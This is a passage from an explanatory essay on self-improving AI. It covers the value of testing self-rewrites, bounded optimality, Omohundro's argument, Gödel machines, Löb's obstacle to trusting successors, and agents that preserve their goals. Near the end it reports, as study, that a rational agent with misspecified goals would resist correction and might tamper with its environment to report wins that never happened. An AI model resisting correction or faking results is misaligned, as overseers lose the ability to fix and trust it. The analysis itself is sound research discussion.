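Now suppose a test can reveal which kind of rewrite this is. The test takes *t* hours, during which the system produces nothing. Afterwards the system adopts a good rewrite and discards a bad one, so its average output per hour is

10 × (0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 1) = 10.6 units.

Over the remaining hours it produces 10.6 × (100 − *t*) units on average, which is more than 1,000 only if *t* is less than about 5.7 hours. In the formula, the value of the computation is 60 − 10.6*t*. A rewrite that would lower expected output if adopted untested can therefore still be worth testing, because the system only has to keep it if it works.

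With 1,000 hours ahead, the limit is about 57 hours. More generally, if the system has *H* hours left, the rewrite has a chance *p* of a proportional gain *g*, and adopting it blind would lose output on average, a perfect test pays when

*t* < *H* × *pg* / (1 + *pg*).

The limit is a fixed share of the remaining time, here about 5.7%. A longer horizon justifies more self-study because the system spends time on a test once but benefits from a good rewrite in every hour that follows. It also makes smaller improvements worth looking for. A 10-hour test needs an average gain of more than 11% to be worthwhile over 100 hours, but just over 1% is enough over 1,000 hours.

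The relevant horizon is how long the rewrite stays useful, which may be much shorter than the system's life. If the system runs for 1,000 hours but any gain from the rewrite lasts only 100 hours after adoption, the test is worth at most 6 hours. Self-study is worth less when the system's tasks are likely to change soon or a better model is likely to replace it.

Real tests also make mistakes. If the test gives the right answer 90% of the time for good and bad rewrites alike, the limit falls from 5.7 hours to 4.5. Below about 54% accuracy, the test is worthless even if it takes no time, because adopting a rewrite that passed would still do more harm than good on average.

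The same arithmetic applies to improvements in testing. Suppose the system expects to run 20 tests of 5 hours each, and could build a tool that halves the time. The tool would save 50 hours, so it is worth building if it takes less than 50 hours to build. If the system expects to run only one test, the tool would save only 2.5 hours. An improvement in the ability to improve is worth more when the system will use that ability many times.

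### Deciding how to decide

The system in the example already knows the chances, the size of the gain and the length of the test, but in practice estimating these would take time. If the test takes 5 hours, running it raises expected output from 1,000 units to 1,007. The system would lose this benefit if it spent more than about 40 minutes deciding whether to run the test. Type II rationality is hard to achieve because of a regress, in which deciding how to use those 40 minutes also takes time, and so does deciding how to make that decision.

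Each further decision has less at stake than the one before, which suggests a sensible system could stop early. But having less at stake doesn't make a decision easier. Russell and Subramanian note that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem, and *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes choosing computations optimally as intractable.

One way out is to estimate the value of each computation as though the system had to act as soon as that computation finished. Russell and Wefald used this one-step estimate, which avoids planning whole sequences of computations. It can be wrong when computations are useful only in combination. Suppose another rewrite brings a 20% gain if two independent parts both work, and a 10% loss otherwise. Each part has a 0.3 chance of working, and the system can check them separately. Adopting the rewrite has a positive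 expected gain only if the chance that both parts work is above one third. If one part passes its check, that chance is still only 0.3, so neither check alone could change the decision, and the one-step estimate gives each a value of zero. But running both checks has a 9% chance of showing that the rewrite works, which makes the pair worth an average of 18 units over 100 hours, before subtracting the time the checks take.

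The true value of information lies between the one-step value, which was too low in this case, and the value of learning everything without using any time or computation, which would have been too high. *Learning to Select Computations* uses these bounds in an algorithm that learns from experience a policy for choosing computations, so it doesn't have to solve the full problem each time.

A simpler solution is a fixed policy, such as a chess program's limit on how many moves ahead it looks. The system in the example could follow a rule of spending at most 5% of its remaining time testing a rewrite of this kind, and would then barely have to deliberate. An anytime algorithm, which gives better answers the longer it runs, makes such rules safer because the system has a usable answer whenever it stops. Russell and Subramanian accept that these methods work well in practice, but see no reason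 to think the rules engineers choose are the best ones.

Their own solution moves the optimisation from the agent to its designer. The designer looks for the program that gets the best results on a given machine, counting all the time the program spends thinking. Such a program is *bounded-optimal*:

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* in *L*_M

*M* is the machine, and *L*_M is the set of programs it can run. **E** is the set of environments a program might face, each with a probability, and *V* is the average value of the outcome when the program runs in those environments. The "argmax" is the program with the highest *V*.

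A perfectly rational agent may be impossible to build, but some program always meets this standard, because the definition compares only programs that the machine can run. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, although nobody knows which. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would choose perfect moves, but it would lose on time because the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

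Russell and Subramanian prove which programs are bounded-optimal in some simple settings, and illustrate the results with a machine that must read the address on each letter and send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. If each second of thought reduces the value of a decision by a fixed amount *c*, the best program runs only the decision procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is the expected quality of its decision and *t* is its running time. The choice is harder when the deadline is uncertain. In their example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running them in that order has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for running only the highest-quality one, because a rough answer is ready early.

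Asymptotic bounded optimality is a weaker standard for harder problems. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best possible program on the original machine.

The designer's search also takes time, perhaps a lot, but the designer finishes before the agent starts work, and the agent can then use the result millions of times. A self-improving system loses this advantage because it is its own designer. Each hour it spends on its design reduces the time it has for work, so the regress returns. Time spent on redesign is easiest to justify when the system will use the new design for a long time, as in the 1,000-hour case.

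Bounded optimality also implies a limit on self-improvement. If a program is bounded-optimal, no other program would do better on average on the same machine in the same environments. The bounded-optimal program may still rewrite parts of itself as it learns, but any gain in overall performance has to come from a better machine or a change in the tasks.

### Approximating an ideal or replacing it

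Philosophers disagree about whether a limited agent is an imperfect version of an ideal one or should meet a different standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some philosophers think complete consistency is the wrong thing to demand, because nobody can check all of their beliefs for consistency. Machines have the same problem, since checking 100 yes-or-no beliefs by going through every combination means looking at up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

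The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep expected utility as the ideal without requiring anyone to use it to make decisions. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic, but no teacher would use them to teach children to add. Similarly, expected utility could define what makes a system's rewrite of itself good without being the method the system uses to choose one.

Russell and Subramanian take roughly this position. They use expected utility to measure an agent's performance from outside, and the agent need not represent it. They suspect, but haven't proved, that speeding up an ideal reasoner is a poor way to reach bounded optimality.

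A self-improving system can make itself worse by bringing its reasoning closer to the ideal. For example, a chess program that replaces its rough rule for judging positions with an exact search reasons more correctly but runs out of time. To tell whether a change is an improvement, the system has to consider the machine it runs on and the task, as well as how rational the new method is.

Pei Wang departs further from the ideal with his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), which Nivel and colleagues adopted for their self-improving machine. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) breaks the assumption into three parts. The system is finite, so it lacks the space to store everything and the time to process it. It is open, so its designers can't specify its tasks in advance. It also works in real time. *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality*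 (2011) argues that minor revisions to the traditional models can't make them fit these conditions. Bounded optimality, for example, requires a list of possible environments and their probabilities, which the designer of an open system can't write.

Wang's alternative includes a logic in which nothing the system learns about the world is permanently certain. As *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains, the idealised version of this logic starts from a finite set of statements and treats a statement as true if it follows from them. Under AIKR, new information keeps arriving and any such statement may need revision, so the logic replaces truth with evidential support, which it measures with two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence depends on the amount of evidence, and in the usual version it equals *n*/(*n* + 1) after *n* observations.

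If a rewrite beats the old version on 9 tasks out of 10, the claim that it is an improvement has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91. If it wins on 90 tasks out of 100, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence rises to 0.99. The system can adopt the rewrite on this evidence, but the claim remains open to revision because confidence never reaches 1.

Nivel and colleagues see AIKR as close to Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Neither idea provides a way to judge which of two systems is better when each is doing its best with what it has. Choosing between versions of a system requires that judgment, so Russell and Subramanian's outside measure of performance still seems necessary. Wang's objection is most convincing when applied to the numbers that go into such a measure.

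In the testing example, a small error in those numbers can reverse the decision. If the chance of a good rewrite is 0.4 instead of 0.3, adopting it without testing brings an average gain of 2% instead of a loss of 1%, so a system that can't tell 0.3 from 0.4 has little basis for deciding without a test. But the most time it should spend on a perfect test hardly changes, going from 5.7 hours to 5.6. If the system were 90% sure that the rewrite was good, the test would be worth less than an hour. Testing is most valuable when the system's existing knowledge barely favours either choice, so rough estimates may be enough to show that a test is worthwhile even when they are too rough to settle the decision without one.

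### Omohundro's argument

If rational decisions get better results, a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to make itself more rational. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that this incentive pushes self-improving systems towards a single design, the expected-utility maximiser of economics, whether they start as neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

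Omohundro's argument, as he presented it in a talk the same year (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), starts from the premise that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and usable energy. He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up these resources without benefit by the system's own standards. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Other vulnerabilities involve probabilities, such as accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

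A theorem then shows that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Earlier versions started from axioms about rational preferences, which an AI might not satisfy. Omohundro considered his version stronger because it shows that violating them harms the agent.

The last step is that self-improving systems will look for these flaws and remove them. Evolution removes only the flaws that cause trouble in practice. Omohundro recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Birds that evolved among such bumpers would have lost this habit. A self-improving system can examine its own design and fix flaws before they cause trouble.

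However, looking for flaws also takes resources. In his 2008 *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that a system will want to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This condition matters a great deal for a limited system. Suppose a flaw wastes 0.1% of the system's output in the testing example. Over 100 hours that is one unit, so removing the flaw is worth six minutes of work. Over 1,000 hours it is worth an hour. The system also has to find the flaw first, and it may search for hours without finding any. A circular preference does no harm until the system meets the options in an order that sends it round the circle, which may never happen for some systems.

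Even with this objection, Omohundro's argument still implies that a limited system should become more rational, but only until the next correction would take more resources than it saves. That may leave many irrationalities in place. A longer life or more computing power would let the system correct more of them, although greater ability also gives it more options to be inconsistent about. Omohundro makes a similar allowance in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), writing that a sufficiently powerful system should aim to approximate the best rational behaviour "for its level of resources". This is close to bounded optimality and much weaker than convergence on the perfectly rational agent of economics.

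Omohundro also gives the general form of the argument about horizons. A system only has to discover and install a more efficient method once, but it benefits for the rest of its life, so it gains most by doing so early. It should keep moving resources to whichever part of itself adds the most value with them, until an extra unit would add the same amount everywhere. For time, this means the system should study itself until another hour of study is worth no more than another hour of work.

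A long horizon also increases the loss from mistakes. If the system in the example adopts a bad rewrite and never reverses it, it loses 100 units over 100 hours but 1,000 units over 1,000 hours. Changes to the system's goals are especially dangerous. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro warned that a subtle change could make the system act badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. The new version might never correct the error, since it would judge its results by the new goals. He therefore expected self-improving systems to study themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before changing anything. The Gödel machine is an extreme example of this caution, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

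## Proof as the test of a self-change

A system that tests a rewrite on sample tasks can adopt a bad one by chance. A valid proof that the rewrite is better rules out this error, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), describes the Gödel machine, a design that relies on such proofs alone. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

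### How a Gödel machine works

The machine has a single life, divided into time steps, and collects rewards along the way. Its utility at step *t* is the total reward it can expect until its life ends at step *T*:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and E averages over the ways the environment might respond. The designer can choose a different utility function, such as worst-case performance, as long as the machine's formal language can express it.

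At the start, two programs share the machine. One deals with the environment and may be quite bad at it. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine's own future. These proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies, which describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next
- the rewards and costs, such as a rule that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1
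- the environment, with anything from a full description of its behaviour to the bare assumption that it follows some computable probability distribution
- the machine's own starting code and utility function, along with ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

(Describing the code inside the code isn't circular, since a program can print its own text.)

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record part of the machine's current memory as a fact, and the available instructions never let an invalid step into a proof. The search succeeds when a proof ends in the target theorem:

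*u*(switch to the new program at time *t*₁) > *u*(keep the current program at time *t*₁)

The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and switching programs take time. If *t*₁ hasn't passed when the check finishes, the machine hands control to the new program, which can overwrite almost everything. The machine can change its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. Omohundro warned of a subtle change in goals that no later version would correct. In a Gödel machine, that could happen only if the axioms or the hardware were faulty.

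### Switching now or searching on

Keeping the current program includes letting the searcher continue, so the right-hand side of the target theorem covers every better rewrite the machine might find later. The machine therefore doesn't simply take the first gain it can prove.

Suppose the system from the previous section has 100 hours left, produces 10 units an hour, and finds a rewrite that raises output by 5% but overwrites the proof searcher. Switching now would produce 1,050 units. If the axioms also imply that ten more hours of searching, alongside normal work, would find a rewrite that raises the original output by 20%, waiting would produce 10 × 10 + 90 × 12 = 1,180 units, so the target theorem is false and the system keeps searching. With only 12 hours left, switching would produce 126 units and waiting 124, so the system should switch. If the first rewrite left the searcher intact,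 the system should adopt it at once even with 100 hours left, because it could still find the second one later and would produce 1,185 units.

This makes the Gödel machine a theory of limited time as well as of proof. Proving the target theorem amounts to proving that delaying the switch to search further has a negative value of computation. The horizon matters too. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. If it received no reward during those ten years, the new hardware would have to raise its yearly reward by more than 11% to make up for the loss.

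Including continued search in the comparison also makes proofs harder. To show that it should give up its searcher for a 5% gain, the machine has to prove something about what the searcher would otherwise have found. Some changes avoid this difficulty, such as a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The new program can still find whatever the old one could, so the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of either option.

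The design still faces the regress of deciding how to decide. The designer sets how the two programs initially share the machine's time. The machine follows this fixed rule, much like a chess program with a set search depth, unless it proves that a different division would be better.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber calls the machine's self-changes "globally optimal". He proves that, if the axioms are consistent, adopting a rewrite through a target theorem has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is short because this comparison is the content of the target theorem.

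The guarantee of optimality covers only the rewrites that the machine adopts. The theorem still holds if the machine never finds a proof and always runs its original program. Bounded optimality is a stronger standard, since it requires the best program that the hardware can run.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true, not just consistent with each other. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the machine's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that it should leave for the supermarket now and work out the details of the route later, since small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. If its axioms give the wrong closing time, the proof is still valid, but the shops may be closed when the machine arrives.

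A proof of improvement does not take the machine beyond the limits of computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a rewrite raises utility from proving that an agent can solve a task outside the class its resources allow. When the proof search, execution and access to the environment are all computable from a fixed set of resources, one unchanging program could simulate the whole history of rewrites. A Gödel machine might therefore become enormously faster, but it could not solve a problem that no program with those resources can solve.

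### Why practical systems gave up proof

The first difficulty is that the search can take too long. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks as the program gets longer. This is optimal in the limited sense that the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable program would need, but the constant can be huge. If the language has ten different instructions, a given program 20 instructions long gets about 1 in 10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps a second, the searcher might take around 3,000 years to run that program for a single step.

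A better theorem prover would shorten the search, but many useful changes still wouldn't have short proofs. For example, a new way of storing past experience might help in some environments and hurt in others, so a proof that it is an improvement has to rely on the axioms about the machine's environment. Weak axioms may not be enough to prove the improvement, and stronger ones may be false. Schmidhuber's easy cases avoid this problem. In one, the environment rewards only repeated presses of a lever, and a short proof shows that the machine should stop its long preparations and start pressing.

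Schmidhuber answers that uncertainty is no obstacle in principle, because the designer can include the axioms of probability and the machine can prove statements about expected reward. But the designer still has to provide a prior, the probabilities of the possible environments before any evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such priors are arbitrary, so an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right for claims about the outside world, but proof keeps its advantage for claims about code, because the designer knows the rules of the programming language.

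A proof that a program is correct or safe applies only to the code it describes. Yampolskiy notes that a self-improving system would have to prove these properties again after each change, though he suspects this would be easier for slightly modified code than for new code. He considers proof-based search optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

Schmidhuber ended his 2006 version of the Gödel machine design by asking which theorems a designer should add as axioms, so that a practical machine would not have to prove them itself. He and Bas Steunebrink published ideas for an implementation in 2011 and 2012. Later systems named after the Gödel machine do not require proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical self-improving systems now rely on statistical approximations or benchmark scores, as the Darwin Gödel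 Machine does when it tests rewritten coding agents. Schmidhuber also co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which describes an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. According to Zhang and colleagues, it estimates how well a line of descendants will do in the long run. This estimate replaces the part of the target theorem that covers later self-changes, but it can be wrong in ways that a proof cannot.

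*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the original structure. One part of the system proposes changes, and a separate part confirms them with a statistical certificate for a stated objective. The system limits the total risk across all its changes and divides that limit among them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof. A stricter certificate lets through fewer bad changes but rejects more good ones or requires more testing.

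### Reasoning about a more capable successor

Even with good axioms and an excellent theorem prover, the machine would have to prove something about a program that may be more capable than itself. If it could predict everything that program would do, it would already be as capable. Researchers call this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning in general terms about a smarter successor *Vingean reflection*.

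People do something similar whenever they decide to think for longer. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player that knows its own workings but can't predict what it will think in the next minute. It still decides to spend that minute thinking, because it expects those thoughts to be aimed at winning.

In a report on this kind of reasoning, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, argued that the usual framework of expected-utility maximisation doesn't respect the Vingean principle (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). They therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered this the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

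*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) relates the difficulty to the agent's place in the world. Traditional theories put the agent outside its environment, where it can model everything in detail and doesn't need to reason about itself. A real agent is part of its environment, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world. A self-improving system is in this position whenever it considers a successor.

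### Löb's theorem

Proof-based agents face a particular obstacle when they reason about successors. Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Anyone who trusts *T* believes that □φ → φ holds for every statement φ, since whatever *T* proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *T* itself can establish this only in trivial cases:

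If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence λ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "□λ → φ", or "if *T* proves λ, then φ". Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If *T* proves λ, it also proves □λ → φ, because that is what λ states.
2. If *T* proves λ, it also proves □λ, because *T* can express the steps of checking a proof.
3. So if *T* proves λ, it proves φ. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □λ → □φ.
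4. Combining this with □φ → φ, *T* proves □λ → φ.
5. That is λ itself, so *T* proves λ and therefore also □λ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, *T* proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that *T* never proves a contradiction. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't trust its own successor

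Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves successors built on the same pattern as itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trusting a successor here means being able to prove that any conclusion the successor reaches will be true.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the problem for an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It doesn't trust this component, so it requires a proof in *T* that each suggestion is at least as good as the default. Suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, which also uses *T* but has a faster component for making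 suggestions.

To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that the successor will never do worse than the default action. The agent can prove from the successor's code that the successor will take either the default action or some action *a* that it has proved in *T* to be at least as good. The agent then has to infer "*a* is at least as good" from "*T* proves that *a* is at least as good", which is a step of the form □φ → φ.

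The agent can't predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs this step for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then have to prove that *every* action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action. Since this is normally false, the agent can't use this argument to approve the successor. The argument would also fail if the successor were an exact copy of the agent.

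Schmidhuber had argued that a proof of the target theorem shows that a rewrite is good for all the later self-changes it affects. This is compatible with the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which limits the proofs the machine can find, because his claim covers only what follows once the machine has a proof. Some rewrites can still pass. If the machine can prove that a new program makes exactly the same choices as the old one using fewer resources, it doesn't need to know whether those choices are good. The difficulty arises when the new program will find proofs, and take actions, that the old one would not.

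Adding an axiom that says anything *T* proves is true doesn't remove the obstacle. The addition is safe if *T* proves only true things, but it creates a stronger system, and the agent still can't trust a successor that uses that stronger system too. An axiom that says all of a system's proofs are sound, including those that use the axiom itself, would make the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how such self-trust could go wrong with an example they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed eventually. In both cases the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed. An agent that uses only standard set theory can't justify waiting,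 so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore also protects agents from some bad arguments, and a good solution has to preserve that protection.

Real agents don't escape the problem by searching only for proofs of limited length, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for such searches too, once the limit is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) strengthens this version by replacing one of its assumptions with a proved bound, and uses it to show how two programs can cooperate. Each cooperates if, within *k* steps, it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. When the two are copies and *k* is large enough, both searches succeed. Trust works here because finding the proof causes the cooperation it predicts, whereas a self-improving agent doesn't make a rewrite good by finding a proof that it is.

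The problem also affects agents that don't act on proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves. The conditions that lead to Löb's theorem are ordinary. One is that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution gives each successor a weaker formal system. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can trust a successor using *T*₆, which can trust one using *T*₅, and so on. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches *T*₀. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ only raises the limit to a thousand, and each successor can still justify less than its predecessor. *Tiling Agents*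 also contains two ways to construct endless sequences in which no agent falls below a set level of deductive power.

A more promising method restricts which statements the agent takes on trust. There is an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only true things, in which each system can trust the next one about statements of the form "for every time *t*, some property that a program can check holds up to *t*". One such property is that the AI has not destroyed the world. Agents can then keep rewriting themselves forever. Fallenstein and Soares show that a claim about total reward can take this form if later rewards count for progressively less. The agent gives up trust in other kinds of statements, such as "someone will press the button eventually", which the procrastinating agent relied on.

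*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers limiting the successor instead. If the successor can only prove theorems, not act, the first agent doesn't have to trust its decisions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean being barred from changing some of its code, as Nivel and colleagues did with the components that manage their machine's motivations. But the machine then can't improve those parts, which might be the ones holding it back.

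Another approach weakens the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle while giving a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. The standard conditions together imply Löb's theorem, so any such logic must drop or weaken at least one of them. As a result, an agent using it can't draw some conclusions about its own knowledge that would normally seem obvious.

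Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced proof with probability. In their system, an agent assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It can know its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly, and this imprecision avoids the contradiction. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects the system in almost the same form. The informal argument for waiting requires only that the agent trust its successor enough, whether through a proof or a high probability.

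*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, also uses probabilities. Its algorithm assigns them to mathematical statements whose truth it can't yet determine, and revises them as it computes. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market in which no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This gives the algorithm a form of self-trust. If it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more now.

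This trust holds only in the long run, and the theory gives no useful limit on how long that is. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Both are serious drawbacks for an agent deciding on a rewrite today. A self-improving agent also needs more than trust in its later beliefs, because it has to trust its successor's *decisions* too.

Researchers also tried to implement some of these ideas in working proof software. MIRI's *New paper* describes results by Ramana Kumar and Fallenstein on higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language used by several proof checkers. Kumar showed that if HOL contains a model of set theory, it also contains a model of itself. The two then planned to build toy agents that reason about themselves inside such software.

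Opinions differ on how much this matters for real systems. Current self-improving agents rely on tests rather than proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from adopting a change. Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect a self-improving system to use it whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. That seems plausible for changes that would be hard to reverse, such as changes to the system's goals.

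### Certifying one's own generality

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) argues that an agent with limited resources can't in general certify that it, or a successor, is an AGI. The result concerns whether any procedure can decide this correctly for every agent, whatever logic the agent uses, which is a different problem from the one Löb's theorem addresses.

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget that covers computing, memory, time and other resources. An agent counts as general if it meets nine conditions. The first is breadth:

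P(performance on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

For example, with θ at 0.7 and δ at 0.05, the agent has to score at least 70% on at least 95% of the tasks. Other conditions cover learning from experience, robustness, well-calibrated confidence and obeying constraints.

The theorem says that no program can take the description of any agent and always answer correctly whether it meets the conditions. It makes three main assumptions:

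- Agents and tasks have finite descriptions, and a program can simulate how they interact.
- Generality depends only on how an agent behaves, so two agents that behave identically are either both general or both not.
- At least one agent within the budget is general and at least one is not.

Majumdar then applies Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide a non-trivial property of this kind for all programs. The theorem applies here because an agent could first run an arbitrary program and then, if that program stops, behave like a known AGI. This agent would be general only if the program stops, so a perfect certifier could tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

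Majumdar concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on a system certifying its own generality or its successor's.

A weak point in the proof is that it applies Rice's theorem, which is about programs that can run forever, to Majumdar's agents, which have a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and the budget limits every run to a fixed number of steps, a checker could in principle run the agent on every task and count the successes. That would decide the question, which would be impossible if the theorem applied. But it could take far more computing than the agent has, just as checking a large set of beliefs for consistency can. Majumdar's practical conclusion is therefore still reasonable for a limited agent that wants certainty, but the obstacle in this case is the amount of computing that checking requires.

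In a related result that bears more directly on self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues prove that it is undecidable in general whether a self-change is an improvement. Schmidhuber had already replied to this kind of objection in his original Gödel machine design. The machine ignores any rewrite whose value it can't prove. It may miss good rewrites this way, but it can avoid bad ones without a procedure that works for every case. He also pointed out that Rice's theorem depends on infinite sets of possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events.

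Particular properties of particular programs are often easy to prove. Suppose a system adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* with a loop that takes *n* steps. It could instead use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which takes three operations however large *n* is. A short proof by induction shows that the two always give the same answer. This proof holds even though no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. If its code is clear enough, a system can similarly prove that a rewrite leaves its goals unchanged or stays within a memory limit.

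Breadth is harder to prove, but a system can estimate it by testing. If an agent passes 1,000 tasks drawn at random, its designers can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 0.3% of tasks drawn in the same way. This estimate can be wrong, so it isn't a certificate in Majumdar's sense, and it applies only to that distribution of tasks. If 6% of the agent's tasks are later of a kind it always fails, it will no longer meet a 95% success requirement, even though the original test was sound.

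## Errors and missing information in repeated self-change

A system that adopts changes based on evidence rather than proof will sometimes adopt a bad one. One mistake may do little damage, but a self-improving system makes many changes, and each version chooses the next. Whether the damage grows depends partly on the kind of mistake. Even a system that judged every change correctly might stop improving if it received no new outside information.

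### A perfectly rational agent

Omohundro argued that a rational agent will protect its goals, because a later version of itself with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses an action and also the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far.

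The agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, and it values later utility less. A unit that arrives *k* steps from now counts as γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a unit ten steps away counts as about 0.35, and the agent's total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for such an agent to evaluate its future:

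- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present goals, but predicts its future actions as though rewriting itself would not affect them.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present goals and correctly predicts how its rewritten self would act.

Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. Typing a certain command instead of a move replaces its goal with one that every situation satisfies perfectly. The hedonistic agent types the command, since this guarantees the highest possible score, and then has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command or damage itself in some other way by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because its new self would win fewer games.

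The theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original goals, in the situations it actually reaches. The proof goes step by step. If the agent is still choosing optimally at step *t*, it won't choose a successor that would act worse after even one possible observation, because that successor has a lower expected value than the current policy. The agent can still make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification.

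Such an agent is harmless only when judged by its original goals. If the designers specified those goals wrongly, it will resist correction. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent cheating by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this changes what the agent observes but not its goals.

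### Four kinds of imperfection

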